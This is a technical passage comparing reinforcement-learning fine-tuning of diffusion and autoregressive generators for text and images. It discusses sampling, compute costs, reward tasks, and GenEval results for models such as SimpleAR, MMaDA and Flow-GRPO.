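The random start causes two of the earlier problems, the ODE sampler's lack of exploration and the bias in the KL penalty. A text diffusion model always starts from the same row of blanks, so it has to make random choices later to produce different answers, and no starting point has an advantage over another.

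Reprocessing the whole output at every step also comes from diffusion. At 512 by 512 pixels, SimpleAR's tokenizer would divide a picture into 1,024 positions, as many as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium uses. Guidance processes each position twice, so SimpleAR, generating token by token with a key-value cache, would process 2,048 positions, compared with 20,480 for ten denoising steps. SimpleAR would still need 1,024 steps in sequence, so it may not be faster.

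The effect of continuous values is harder to separate from that of diffusion, because the evidence includes no image generator that produces continuous values one at a time and learns from rewards. Geng and colleagues considered it unclear how to apply reinforcement learning to such models. Discrete diffusion for images provides a partial check. *Visual Generation in the New Era* describes MMaDA, which uses one diffusion network for text and images and trains it with UniGRPO. Raajesh and colleagues class UniGRPO among the ELBO methods for text. Its use in a model for both media supports the view that diffusion makes the probability intractable.

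The text and image studies also had different tasks, which makes the effect of the medium hard to isolate. The text diffusion studies rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, puzzles and programming tasks, while most of the image studies rewarded appearance or fit to a prompt. A diffusion language model trained to write pleasing stories would also have to rely on an imperfect preference model. The difficulty of checking images is more specific to the medium.

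We can't tell from final scores which kind of generator is easier to align. LlamaGen's GenEval score rose only from 0.31 to 0.32 in Yuan's experiment, a far smaller gain than Flow-GRPO achieved with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. But LlamaGen started as a much weaker model, and only Flow-GRPO used GenEval as its reward.
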